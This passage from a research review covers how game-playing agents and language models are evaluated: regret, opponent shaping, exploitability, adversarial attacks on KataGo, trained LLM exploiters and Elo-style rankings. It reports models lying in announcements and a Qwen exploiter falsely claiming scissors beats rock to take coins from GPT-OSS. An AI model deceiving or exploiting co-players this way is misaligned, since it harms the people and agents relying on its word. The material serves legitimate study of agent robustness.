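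The researchers calculated how much more often a model cooperated with generous opponents than with extortionate ones, and how much less often it cooperated after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. Tit-for-tat (TFT) would score 100 percentage points on the second measure. The three models trained to reason at length cooperated 29 points more with generous opponents on average, ranging from 53 for Qwen3-8B to 2 for Olmo. The two ordinary instruction-tuned models cooperated almost equally with both kinds of opponent, and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 28 points more after being exploited than after mutual cooperation.

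Jung and colleagues regard the instruction-tuned models as too compliant and the reasoning models as short-sighted. In one example of this short-sightedness, Qwen supposed that its opponent would cooperate with probability p, calculated that cooperating would earn 3p and defecting 4p + 1, and defected. This calculation treats p as unaffected by Qwen's own behavior, an assumption also built into external regret. Reminding Qwen that the best move in a single round may not give the highest total widened its gap between generous and extortionate opponents from 53 points to 80, but the same reminder did not help Llama.

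However, a wide gap can also come from poor play. Consider an extortioner that fixes its gain over mutual defection at three times the co-player's gain. Over a long match, a player that always cooperates with it earns about 1.9 points a round, while a player that always defects earns 1. Cooperating is therefore the better response, even though the extortioner then earns about 3.7. Punishing an extortioner helps only if it might change its strategy, and the opponents in this experiment followed fixed rules. The reasoning models mostly ended up near mutual defection with the extortioners.

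### Adaptation that doesn't raise payoffs

An agent can change its behavior a great deal during a match without earning more. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents announce their moves before choosing them, over ten rounds. In one of the six games, diners split a restaurant bill equally, and each does best by ordering the expensive meal whatever the others order. When Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 played together, they at first promised to order cheaply but then ordered the expensive meal. By the fourth round they announced the expensive meal honestly. Their trust in one another rose, but their payoffs stayed at 2.00 throughout.

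In the same game, a single Llama 4 Maverick agent playing with four Claude agents averaged 0.02 points a round, compared with 2.62 for the others. Llama seems to have treated the announcements as commitments and ordered cheaply in response. The gap appeared in the first round and was still there in the tenth, even though Llama saw everyone's actual orders after each round.

Agents that each adapt sensibly can also leave the whole group worse off. In *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), five agents pick apples in an orchard where picked apples grow back only if others remain nearby. The agents play five trials of up to 400 steps on the same map and keep notes between trials. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 preserved the orchard much longer than teams of the other seven models, because they waited for apples to regrow. Their orchards lasted longest in the second trial, but not as long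 in later trials. In almost all their notes from the third trial on, the Claude agents concluded that restraint did not benefit them, since the others would take whatever they left.

Claude's advantage disappeared when it shared the orchard with four other models. In a related game where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, Claude kept cleaning while two of its teammates almost stopped. The mixed team did well, but Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself. Guo and colleagues tested only three maps per game, so the size of these effects is uncertain.

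### Keeping several hypotheses about the opponent

Some researchers add an explicit procedure for predicting the co-player. Liu, Zhang and Wen (2026), in *Solving Repeated Games with Large Language Model*, had GPT-4o propose several hypotheses about the opponent's strategy, for example that it counters the agent's last move. Each hypothesis predicts the next move and has a score V, which changes after every round:

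V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

Here r is 1 if the prediction was right and −1 if it was wrong. The agent relies on hypotheses that score at least 0.7. A hypothesis that starts at zero needs four correct predictions in a row to reach that threshold, and a single wrong prediction always drops it below. The agent therefore abandons hypotheses quickly but adopts them fairly slowly, which matters in a ten-round match.

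Averaged over five runs, the method earned the most against all five scripted opponents in 20-round rock-paper-scissors. In the prisoner's dilemma it did about as well as plain GPT-4o, earning more against TFT and less against GRIM. A simpler version got stuck in mutual defection with TFT, but the full version escaped.

The researchers attribute the agent's return to cooperation to a reflection step, in which the agent reviews its past choices using regret. But their regret formula holds the opponent's move fixed, so in the prisoner's dilemma it counts every cooperative move as a mistake and never counts a defection as one. Something else in the procedure probably caused the return to cooperation.

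### Opponent shaping

An agent can also choose its moves to influence what the co-player learns, which researchers call *opponent shaping*. An early method, LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, 2018), takes the opponent's next learning step into account when updating the agent. Ordinary learning agents tend to learn to defect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that LOLA's developers were surprised when their agents learned tit-for-tat instead. But LOLA has to know the opponent's learning rule, and it considers only the immediate effect on the opponent's learning.

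In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) tried a method without those restrictions on gemma-2-2b-it, a small open language model. One agent was an ordinary learner, which saw the last round and updated its weights after every 20-round game to raise its own score. The other, the shaper, also saw a running count of past outcomes and updated its weights only after every five games, so its training rewarded moves that raised its later scores by changing what the other agent learned. The table shows average payoffs per round after training.

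| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. In chicken, each player wants the other to swerve, and both suffer if neither does. In the stag hunt, both players earn the most by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare alone is safer. Shaping helped both players in the stag hunt because it steered the ordinary learner towards the stag. Giving an ordinary learner extra information about past play did not produce the same effects.

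The victims could easily have avoided being exploited. Constant defection would have guaranteed them 1 point a round in the prisoner's dilemma, and random choices would have guaranteed them an average of zero in matching pennies. The experiment therefore shows how badly a simple learner can go wrong, but it is weaker evidence about more capable agents. It used a single small model that chose each move with one word, without reasoning or conversation, in games with two players and two actions. It did not test whether larger models would be better at shaping opponents or at resisting shaping.

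### Opponents prepared in advance

Policy regret depends on the opponent, so an agent can have none and still receive a poor payoff. For example, an agent that always cooperates with the extortioner described above has no policy regret but gives up most of the gains from cooperation. Weis and colleagues' agent had learned to respond well to unfamiliar opponents within a match, and the new agent trained against it exploited this ability.

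Most of the tests here used scripted opponents, copies of the same model, or other models that nobody had prepared for the match. An agent that responds well to all of them may still lose to an opponent that has studied it beforehand. For instance, Gemini and GPT-5.1 were competitive with ready-made rock-paper-scissors bots, but a bot trained on thousands of their past games might detect patterns that those bots did not.

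## Exploitability: how much a dedicated opponent can gain

The *exploitability* of a fixed strategy is how much an opponent can gain by studying it before the match and playing a best response. Unlike regret, which depends on the opponents an agent meets, exploitability depends only on the strategy and the game.

### Exploitability in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee itself against every possible opponent is called the *value* of the game, v. If u(s, t) is the average payoff from using strategy s against an opponent who uses t, then:

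Exploitability of s = v − minₜ u(s, t)

In a zero-sum game, a strategy's minimum payoff is its payoff against a best response, because any gain for the opponent is an equal loss for the player.

In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 point for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, the value is 0, so exploitability is simply what a best responder wins on average. Suppose a player chooses rock 20% of the time, paper 20% and scissors 60%. An opponent would average the following with each move:

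| Opponent's move | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 60% | 20% | 0.4 |
| Paper | 20% | 60% | −0.4 |
| Scissors | 20% | 20% | 0 |

The best response is to play rock every time, so the player's exploitability is 0.4 points a round. A player who chooses the three moves equally often has an exploitability of zero.

An unexploitable strategy may still win very little. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move equally often only breaks even against a player who always chooses rock, although playing paper would win every time. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar gap in Leduc, a tiny version of poker. Against a badly flawed agent, a near-equilibrium strategy won only about 30% of what a best response could have won, so the head-to-head result greatly understated the agent's weakness.

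A related measure, *NashConv*, applies to a whole set of strategies, one per player. It adds up what each player could gain by changing its strategy alone:

NashConv = Σᵢ [ max over sᵢ′ of uᵢ(sᵢ′, s₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(s) ]

Here s is the full set of strategies, and s₋ᵢ is everyone's strategy except player i's. NashConv is zero exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium. If two players both use the 20/20/60 mix, they average 0 against each other, and either could gain 0.4 by switching to rock, so NashConv is 0.8. Timbers and colleagues divide NashConv by the number of players and call the result exploitability, which is 0.4 in this example. Martin and Sandholm (2023), in *ApproxED*, use "exploitability" for the undivided sum, 0.8.

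### Exact calculation in small games

Freezing the target's strategy turns the game into a single-player problem, because the target then behaves like part of the environment. A computer can use the target's known probabilities to find the best action at each final decision, then work backwards one step at a time to the start. If the target holds hidden cards, the best responder can't tailor its action to the actual hand, so it must choose the action with the best average result across all the hands the target might have, weighted by how likely each hand is given the target's play so far.

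This calculation covers every possible history, so the time it takes depends on the size of the game. In Leduc poker it takes about 30 millionths of a second. According to Timbers and colleagues, it is barely feasible for two-player limit Texas hold'em, which has about 10¹⁴ decision points, and infeasible for Go, which has about 10¹⁷⁰. A ten-round prisoner's dilemma is much smaller, but a researcher would still need a language model's probabilities at 349,525 decision points, unless the model's strategy depends only on the previous round.

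### Training an exploiter in large games

In larger games, researchers freeze the strategy, train an *exploiter* against it and report the exploiter's gain. Timbers and colleagues built a general-purpose exploiter from a neural network and a search procedure that could look up the target's move probabilities. In two games small enough to compute NashConv exactly, it found between 86% and 99.6% of the exact value.

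They also tried three crude targets in no-limit poker with restricted bet sizes. The table compares their exploiter with *local best response*, an older poker method that looks a short way ahead and assumes the target will keep calling. Results are in big blinds (a standard forced bet) per game.

| Target | Exact NashConv | Trained exploiter | Local best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
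| Always calls | 2.33 | 1.61 | 2.31 |
| Plays at random | 8.80 | 8.71 | 5.69 |

Each of the two methods missed about a third of the available gain against a target that the other exploited almost fully, so trying several kinds of exploiter and reporting the largest gain is safer.

The largest gain found is only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better exploiter might find more. Failure to find any gain is especially weak evidence that an agent can't be exploited. In chess, Timbers and colleagues' exploiter learned to beat an early version of an agent modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero, but failed against versions with at least twice as much training. The researchers think it never won a game by chance and so had nothing to learn from. The agent was still far from unbeatable, since it could not defeat the stronger settings of Stockfish, a standard chess program.

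*Beyond Reasoning* (Dewey, Botyánszki and colleagues, 2025) describes its exploiters more fully than most papers do. The researchers trained an agent to play Liar's Poker, a bluffing game, then trained exploiters against frozen copies of it for a million steps each. In the three-player version, where the most an exploiter could win was 2 units a round, one won about 1 against an early copy but only about 0.25 against later ones. Quadrupling the size of the exploiter's network did not help, which makes it less likely that the network was too small. A longer run or a different algorithm might still have won more, so the result is, as the researchers say, a lower bound.

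Exploitability is also too coarse for games like chess and Go, where the only outcomes are a win, a loss and sometimes a draw. A champion that only one line of play can beat is exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns. Timbers and colleagues suggested also measuring how much training an exploiter needs, and Go researchers have since done this.

### Attacks on Go programs

KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, plays far better than any human in ordinary games. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacker that was trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and beat it in 97% of games. The attacker led KataGo to build a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo wrongly evaluated as safe, and then captured the group. The attack worked even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, and one of the researchers learned to carry it out without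 a computer. Against other opponents, the attacker was weak enough that human amateurs could beat it.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, already used by KataGo's developer, was to add examples of the ring attack to KataGo's training games. The second was a more thorough version of the first, with nine rounds of alternately training an attacker and a defender. The third was a Go program built on a transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case the original design was causing the weakness. The table shows how newly trained attackers did against each defence. KataGo is already superhuman when it examines 64 positions per move.

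| Defended program | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by the final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Ring, by a separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
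| Transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and the rules then forbid it from recapturing. The other attacks are variations on the original ring, which human players can easily learn to avoid. The defended programs learned to beat the attackers they had trained against, but small changes to the shape of the ring beat them again.

Some of these attacks took little computation to develop. Training the gift attacker took 6% of the computation used to train its target, and training the separate attacker took less than 5%. More search by the defender almost stopped the second attacker, so the nine rounds of training did make the program harder to exploit. Over those rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them. A developer who can keep updating a program is therefore in a better position than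 its exploitability at any one moment suggests.

Tseng and colleagues' study appears to be the latest systematic test of Go defences. None of the three defences it tested withstood newly trained attackers. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but the transformer program's failure in the study suggests that transformers alone will not stop such attacks.

### Forty-three bots playing rock-paper-scissors

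Training a new exploiter for every agent takes a lot of computation. Testing agents against a collection of existing programs takes less. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) tests agents in 1,000-round matches against 43 bots, most of them from two programming competitions held in the early 2000s. An agent's *population return* is its average score per match against the bots, and its *within-population exploitability* is the most that any one bot wins from it per match on average.

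| Agent | Population return | Within-population exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.15 | 3.65 |
| Iocaine Powder | 255.00 | 5.00 |
| Chinchilla 70B (language model) | 201.00 | 45.80 |
| Equal mixing | 0.00 | 9.31 |
| Always rock | −610.20 | 1,000.00 |

Greenberg and Iocaine Powder each won one of the original competitions. Both make several predictions of the opponent's next move, including some based on how the opponent might be predicting theirs, and follow whichever has worked best so far.

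Greenberg looks less exploitable than equal mixing, but it can't be, because equal mixing has an exploitability of zero. The 9.31 is partly due to chance. In a 1,000-round match between random players, the winning margin has a standard deviation of about 26 points. Some of the 43 bots will have had lucky averages, and the measure uses the luckiest bot's result. Lanctot and colleagues add that the computer's random numbers were not truly random. Their own random bot, which averaged its results over 1,000 matches per opponent, scored only 1.2. A researcher can avoid most of this bias by choosing the best exploiter in one set of matches and measuring its gain in another.

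The bots can also miss real weaknesses. To measure how much they missed, Lanctot and colleagues trained eight exploiters against each bot separately, using two learning algorithms with four memory lengths. The best of the eight won 420.3 points per match on average, compared with 316.1 for the best of the existing bots, or 75.2% as much. The existing bots probably won less because they have to infer their opponent's strategy during the match, whereas a trained exploiter has already played the same opponent for up to millions of matches. Most of the bots also rely on fixed assumptions about how opponents behave, which may not match a target's particular weakness.

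The language model Chinchilla had a true exploitability of 1,000, about 22 times the measured figure. It predicted its opponent's next move from the record of the match, and the software then played whatever beat that move. No random choice was involved, so an opponent with a copy of the model could predict every move and win all 1,000 rounds.

Population return also has a weakness, because an agent may do well only against familiar bots. A learning agent trained against all 43 bots earned about 220 points per match. When trained on 33 bots and tested against the other ten, it earned only 120 to 130.

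### Language models and unpredictable choices

Newer language models still have trouble being unpredictable. Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six of them on a version of matching pennies with unequal prizes. In the most lopsided version, with the smallest base prize, the payoffs to Row and Column are:

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | $80, $10 | $10, $20 |
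| **Row plays Bottom** | $10, $20 | $20, $10 |

At equilibrium, Row plays Top half of the time and Column plays Left one time in eight. The $80 prize doesn't affect Row's probabilities, because Row has to keep Column indifferent between Left and Right, and Column's prizes haven't changed. But when the models reasoned before choosing, all six played Top as Row at least 95% of the time. A Column player who expects this can always play Right and collect about $20, compared with $15 at equilibrium.

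In many of the replies Foster read, the model had worked out the correct probabilities and then picked one action, so he gave the models a tool that returned a random number. To estimate how much an opponent could gain, he used half of a model's answers to each prompt to choose the opponent's action and the other half to measure that action's payoff. The gains below are percentages of the opponent's equilibrium payoff, averaged over both roles and all versions of the game.

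| Model | Gain without the tool | Gain with the tool | Upper limit with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 56.2% | 13.7% | 18.8% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25.8% | −1.5% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 24.1% | 11.1% | 16.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 23.6% | 3.7% | 18.5% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 21.5% | 3.9% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 15.9% | 6.6% | 15.5% |

The last column gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval for what an opponent could gain if it knew the model's exact probabilities. For Haiku and Luna, the measured gains with the tool are statistically indistinguishable from zero, but the upper limits are too high to call either model unexploitable. The opponent in this test saw only five answers to each prompt from Haiku, Luna and Gemini, and only 20 from each of the other models.

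All six models followed stated probabilities closely when they had the tool, so their remaining errors came mostly from how they chose to play. Gemma used the tool in only 7% of its decisions in the two versions with a larger prize for Row. Nemotron used it in 94% of them but still picked the wrong probabilities as Column. On average, Nemotron's choices were closer to equilibrium than Gemini's, yet it was about twice as exploitable. Gemini almost always played Right as Column, which lets Row earn at most $20 in the game above, compared with $18.75 at equilibrium. Nemotron played Left far too often, which gave Row more chances to win the $80.

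These results come from single choices, each in a new conversation, and a repeated match could turn out quite differently. In a separate task, Foster asked the models to choose between two letters with equal probability, ten times in a row, and showed them their earlier choices but gave them no tool. Five of the six chose each letter about half of the time, but they switched letters in 80% to 99% of consecutive choices. An opponent who knew only the overall frequencies would gain almost nothing, but one who could see the previous choice would usually guess the next. Gemma chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences, so an opponent could always work out the tenth choice from the first nine. The task had no opponent, and a model in a real match might also respond to its opponent's moves.

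### Training one language model to exploit another

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained exploiters in a general-sum game called Trust-and-Split. In each of ten rounds, two players divide ten coins. Each player has a private rock, paper or scissors hand. A coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 point to the other. The players exchange one message each and then say how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they receive coins in proportion to their requests.

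If the player with the winning hand always gets all ten coins, each player averages 50 points a round. If both players always ask for everything, they get five coins each, worth 50 points to one player and 5 to the other, so they average 27.5 points.

The researchers froze GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, and trained the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B to earn as much as possible against it. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to exploit the larger model. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS accepted this. Qwen's payoff kept rising while GPT-OSS's fell. These results are averaged over three training runs, each taking about 56 hours on one graphics processor. In a single run against GPT-5 nano, another OpenAI model, Qwen also learned to exploit its opponent after about 150 steps. Both targets were set to low reasoning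 effort, and GPT-OSS apparently used its reasoning for arithmetic without considering whether the claim was true. More reasoning might well have kept this particular trick from working.

Piche and colleagues then looked for a training method that would produce a less exploitable agent. They adapted *Advantage Alignment*, an opponent-shaping method developed for small neural networks. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a move becomes more likely if it has a positive *advantage*, meaning that it led to a higher payoff than usual. Advantage Alignment also considers the co-player's advantage. The weight on the agent's move in round t is:

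Aₜ + βγBₜ × Σ γᵗ⁻ᵏAₖ, summed over earlier rounds k

A is the agent's own advantage, B is the co-player's, β sets the strength of the extra term, and γ gives less weight to older rounds. If the agent has recently been doing well, the sum is positive and training favours moves that help the co-player, whereas if it has been doing badly, training favours moves that hurt the co-player. The resulting behaviour resembles tit-for-tat.

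The researchers froze the Advantage Alignment agents and trained new exploiters against them. Averaged over eight runs, the exploiters ended up cooperating. The same training method had succeeded against GPT-OSS, so it can find exploits in this game. But all the exploiters were 7B models trained with one algorithm, and a stronger exploiter might still find a weakness.

The method was not fully reliable. Two of the eight Advantage Alignment agents learned to be greedy in Trust-and-Split. With the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down and the model began producing malformed text. All the games had only two players.

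### What goes wrong in general-sum games

In a general-sum game, what the opponent gains and what the agent loses can be very different amounts. Consider a language model playing as Column in the game with the $80 prize, against an opponent who plays a best response:

| Model always plays | Opponent earns | Opponent's gain over equilibrium | Model earns | Model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | $80 | $61.25 | $10 | $5 |
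| Right | $20 | $1.25 | $10 | $5 |

The opponent gains 49 times as much when the model always plays Left as when it always plays Right, but the model loses the same amount either way. Foster's percentages have the same limitation because they measure only the opponent's gain.

A co-player's gain can also benefit the agent. If an exploiter starts out greedy and learns to cooperate with an Advantage Alignment agent, both earn more. A rise in the exploiter's payoff alone therefore doesn't show exploitation, and researchers need to report the agent's payoff too.

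A strategy can also be hard to exploit but earn low payoffs. The table shows average payoffs per round in Trust-and-Split for three kinds of agent that Piche and colleagues trained. The cooperative agents learned to maximize the two players' combined payoff, and the greedy agents learned to maximize their own.

| Agent | With an agent of the same kind | With a greedy agent | What the greedy agent earns |
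|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

The greedy agent earns more than the other agents against a greedy co-player, so a test that measures only exploitation would rank it first. But when each agent plays with its own kind, the greedy agent earns the least. The Advantage Alignment agent earns about 14 points a round more than the greedy agent in that case, and only about 1 point less against greedy co-players. NashConv does not capture this difference either, since it is zero at any equilibrium, even one with low payoffs.

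The opponent's goals also matter. In a social dilemma, a selfish opponent may do best by cooperating, while a hostile one would defect no matter how much it loses by doing so. An agent can therefore do well against selfish opponents without being protected from hostile ones. Dewey and colleagues also point out that once a third player is added, an equilibrium strategy no longer provides the worst-case protection that it does in a two-player zero-sum game.

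### What to report instead

For a general-sum game, researchers should report at least four payoffs:

- what the agent earns with a copy of itself
- what it earns against an exploiter trained to maximize its own payoff
- what that exploiter earns, compared with what a copy of the agent would earn in its place
- what the agent earns against an exploiter rewarded only for lowering the agent's payoff.

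The last of these is an estimate of the agent's worst-case result. The true figure may be lower, since a better exploiter might reduce it further.

These figures mean little without the exploiter's budget. Foster's opponent needed only a handful of observed choices, Piche and colleagues' exploiters needed hours on one graphics processor, and one of the Go attackers needed more than 500 days of processor time to win most of its games at a moderate level of search. An agent that resists an attack with a small budget may be helpless against one with a larger budget. The reported budget should include the number of matches or queries, the computing time, the exploiter's starting point, and whether the exploiter could see the target's move probabilities or only its moves. A plot of the exploiter's gain against its budget is better still, because it shows whether the gain had levelled off when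 training stopped.

The number of training runs matters for a similar reason. Piche and colleagues reported averages over their runs, which show what a typical attempt achieves. But a real adversary can run the training several times and keep the best result, so the best run is a better estimate of exploitability if researchers test it again on new matches. If every run fails, researchers can strengthen the result by showing that the same exploiter can beat a target with a known weakness.

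## Elo ratings and ratings based on game equilibria

Developers who want to rank agents usually play them against each other and fit ratings to the results, since exploitability doesn't show how agents fare against one another. The best-known rating system is the one Arpad Elo devised for chess players.

### How Elo works

An *Elo rating* is a single number per player, and the difference between two ratings predicts who will win. If players i and j have ratings rᵢ and rⱼ, the predicted chance that i wins is:

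pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + 10^((rⱼ − rᵢ)/400))

After a match, player i's rating changes as follows:

rᵢ ← rᵢ + K × (S − pᵢⱼ)

Here S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss, and K scales the rating change. Player j's rating changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. Suppose K is 32 and a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1400. The formula gives the higher-rated player a 76% chance of winning. A win raises its rating by 32 × 0.24, or about 8 points, and a loss lowers it by about 24.

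AI leaderboards usually fit all the ratings together to all the results, using Elo's prediction formula (the *Bradley–Terry model*). *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) showed that the ratings settle when each player's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. So if all pairs play equally often, Elo ranks players by total wins, regardless of whom they beat.

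Adding 100 points to every rating would not change any prediction, so a rating only describes a player's strength relative to a particular pool at a particular time. The formula also assumes that strength lies on a single scale and that odds multiply along it. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1, and B beats C at 3 to 1, the formula implies that A beats C at 9 to 1.

Real results may not fit this pattern. Suppose that A wins 60% of its games against B and 60% against C, while B wins 95% of its games against C. A is favored against both opponents, but if each pair plays 100 games, B wins 135 in total and A wins 120. Elo therefore rates B about 39 points above A and predicts that B will win 56% of their games. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2023) showed that such errors occur across a range of win rates.

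### Cycles

Elo has a more basic problem with *intransitivity*, a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If rock, paper and scissors each play the others equally often, all three get the same rating. Elo then predicts even odds in every match, although the result of every match is certain. The attack on KataGo also produced a cycle: KataGo beats human amateurs, amateurs can beat the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo.

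Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *multidimensional Elo*, which gives each player two extra numbers, a and b, as well as its rating. With ratings measured in natural logarithms, the prediction is:

log-odds that i beats j = rᵢ − rⱼ + (aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ)

The extra numbers act as coordinates. Rock, paper and scissors have equal ratings and sit at equal distances around a circle. For each player, the term in brackets is positive against the neighbor on one side and negative against the neighbor on the other. The table shows how well each method fitted the win rates of three Go programs, two of them versions of AlphaGo.

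| Match | Actual | Elo | Multidimensional Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value network) beats AlphaGo (policy network) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy network) beats Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen beats AlphaGo (value network) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo gave the wrong favorite in two of the three matches. The extra numbers corrected both errors, but they do not produce a ranking, and more complicated cycles require more numbers.

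*Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan, 2024) proved that when strategies beat each other in a cycle, Elo ratings also depend on who plays whom. For example, in a version of rock-paper-scissors where the favored move wins 75% of the time, scissors ends up 191 points above paper and paper 191 above rock if rock and scissors never meet. Elo then predicts that scissors will beat rock 90% of the time, but it would actually win 25%. Leaving out a different pair would put a different move on top. Playing more matches doesn't fix this if the schedule stays the same.

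How much this matters depends on how common cycles are. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2021) looked for cycles in over a billion records of human games. They found the most at middling ratings, around 1300 to 1700, and fewer among the weakest and strongest players. They suggest that cycles make it harder for players to improve, but most players are also in this range, so the overlap is fairly weak evidence. Bertrand and colleagues consider real games mostly free of cycles, but found that an alternative to Elo predicted results significantly better.

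There are signs of cycles among language models too. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google platform where models play games against each other. GPT-5 mini lost the most chips of the ten models that played poker, yet it won 65% of its matches against Gemini 3 Pro and 55% against Gemini 3 Flash. Flash made a profit overall, so it probably beat at least one of the seven models that beat GPT-5 mini, which would complete a cycle.

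### Copies and Nash averaging

Suppose a second, identical scissors player joins rock, paper and scissors. Each player now has three opponents. Rock beats both scissors players and loses to paper, so it scores 2/3 on average. Paper scores 1/3, and each scissors player scores 1/2, counting the draw with its copy. No strategy has changed, but rock now looks best. Elo rates rock 183 points above paper and predicts that rock will win 74% of their matches, although paper always beats rock.

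Copies of an agent can distort Elo's predictions even when there is no cycle. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. With ten copies of B in the pool, Elo predicts that A will beat C only 63% of the time. A developer could easily cause a similar error by accident by entering several versions of one model.

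Balduzzi and colleagues' answer to copies is *Nash averaging*. It treats the table of results as a *meta-game*, in which each of two players chooses a whole strategy to field and receives the average match result as its payoff. The method has three steps:

1. Find the mix of strategies that no strategy on the list can beat on average. This is the Nash equilibrium of the meta-game.
2. If several mixes qualify, choose the one that spreads its weight most evenly.
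3. Rate each strategy by its average payoff against that mix.

Balduzzi and colleagues use log-odds as payoffs, but 1 for a win and −1 for a loss is enough here. With the extra scissors player, a mix is unbeatable if it gives rock 1/3, paper 1/3 and the two scissors players 1/3 between them. The second step splits the scissors share equally:

| | Average score | Weight in the mix | Payoff against the mix |
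|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 2/3 | 1/3 | −1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 0 |
| Paper | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 0 |
| Each scissors | 1/2 | 1/6 | −1/3 + 1/3 = 0 |

All four players now tie at zero, just as the original three did. Adding a hundred more scissors players wouldn't change these ratings, and neither would adding many weak players that get no weight in the mix, so an agent can't improve its rating by beating weak opponents.

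The drawback is that the method may ignore most of the data. Lanctot and colleagues applied it to eight game-playing programs and 54 Atari games, with one player of the meta-game choosing the program and the other choosing the game. Only four of the 54 games received any weight. When they added a human and a program that moved at random, the method again gave weight to four games, but only one of them was among the original four. In a test of 25 language models on eight tasks, it put 86.5% of the weight on the only task where GPT-4 did not come first, and GPT-4 tied with the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo.

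The weights can also change abruptly. In an example from Balduzzi and colleagues, a tiny change in the results moves the equilibrium from an even split between two agents to a single agent. The method works only for two-player zero-sum games, because other games can have many equilibria with different payoffs.

### Alpha-rank

*α-Rank* (2019) introduced a method that also works for general-sum games and for more than two players. In its simplest form, the method models a population in which everyone uses the same strategy. Occasionally, one member tries a different strategy, which either dies out or takes over the whole population. A parameter α controls how strongly payoffs affect which outcome occurs. *α^α-Rank* (2019) explains that a large α makes it very unlikely that a worse strategy will replace a better one. A strategy's score is the long-run share of time the population spends using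 it.

Rock, paper and scissors each score one third, because each replaces the one it beats. According to *OpenSpiel* (2019), the calculation remains practical in general games, where finding a Nash equilibrium may be impractical.

But copies of a strategy can still change alpha-rank's scores. With two scissors players on the list, a population of paper players has two possible successors instead of one, so it lasts half as long on average. If worse strategies never take over, rock's score rises to 40%, and paper and each scissors player score 20%. The scores also depend on the assumed evolutionary process, in which new strategies appear one at a time and at random. Developers looking for a weakness in a rival's agent would not choose strategies at random.

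### Rankings by vote

Lanctot and colleagues proposed treating evaluation as an election. Each task or match is a voter that ranks the agents from best to worst, and a voting rule combines the rankings. This avoids comparing, say, a score in one Atari game with a score in another.

Lanctot and colleagues favor a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*. For each pair of agents, the rule subtracts the number of voters who prefer the second from the number who prefer the first. It uses these margins as the payoffs of a zero-sum game and finds the equilibrium. An agent that beats every other agent in a majority of votes gets all the weight. If there is no such agent, several share it. Adding copies of an agent does not affect the others' standing, which is true of only two of the other eight voting rules they compared.

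They also tested whether voting rules could predict results in Diplomacy, a seven-player game of alliances and betrayals. They ranked players using about 28,000 human games and checked the rankings against 3,000 others. Copeland's rule, which ranks players by how many opponents they beat head to head, was the most accurate voting rule and made fewer errors than Elo. However, adding copies of a player can change its rankings. Voting rules need only the games people actually played, which is a practical advantage because a complete payoff table for the 52,958 players in the data would have more than 10³² entries.

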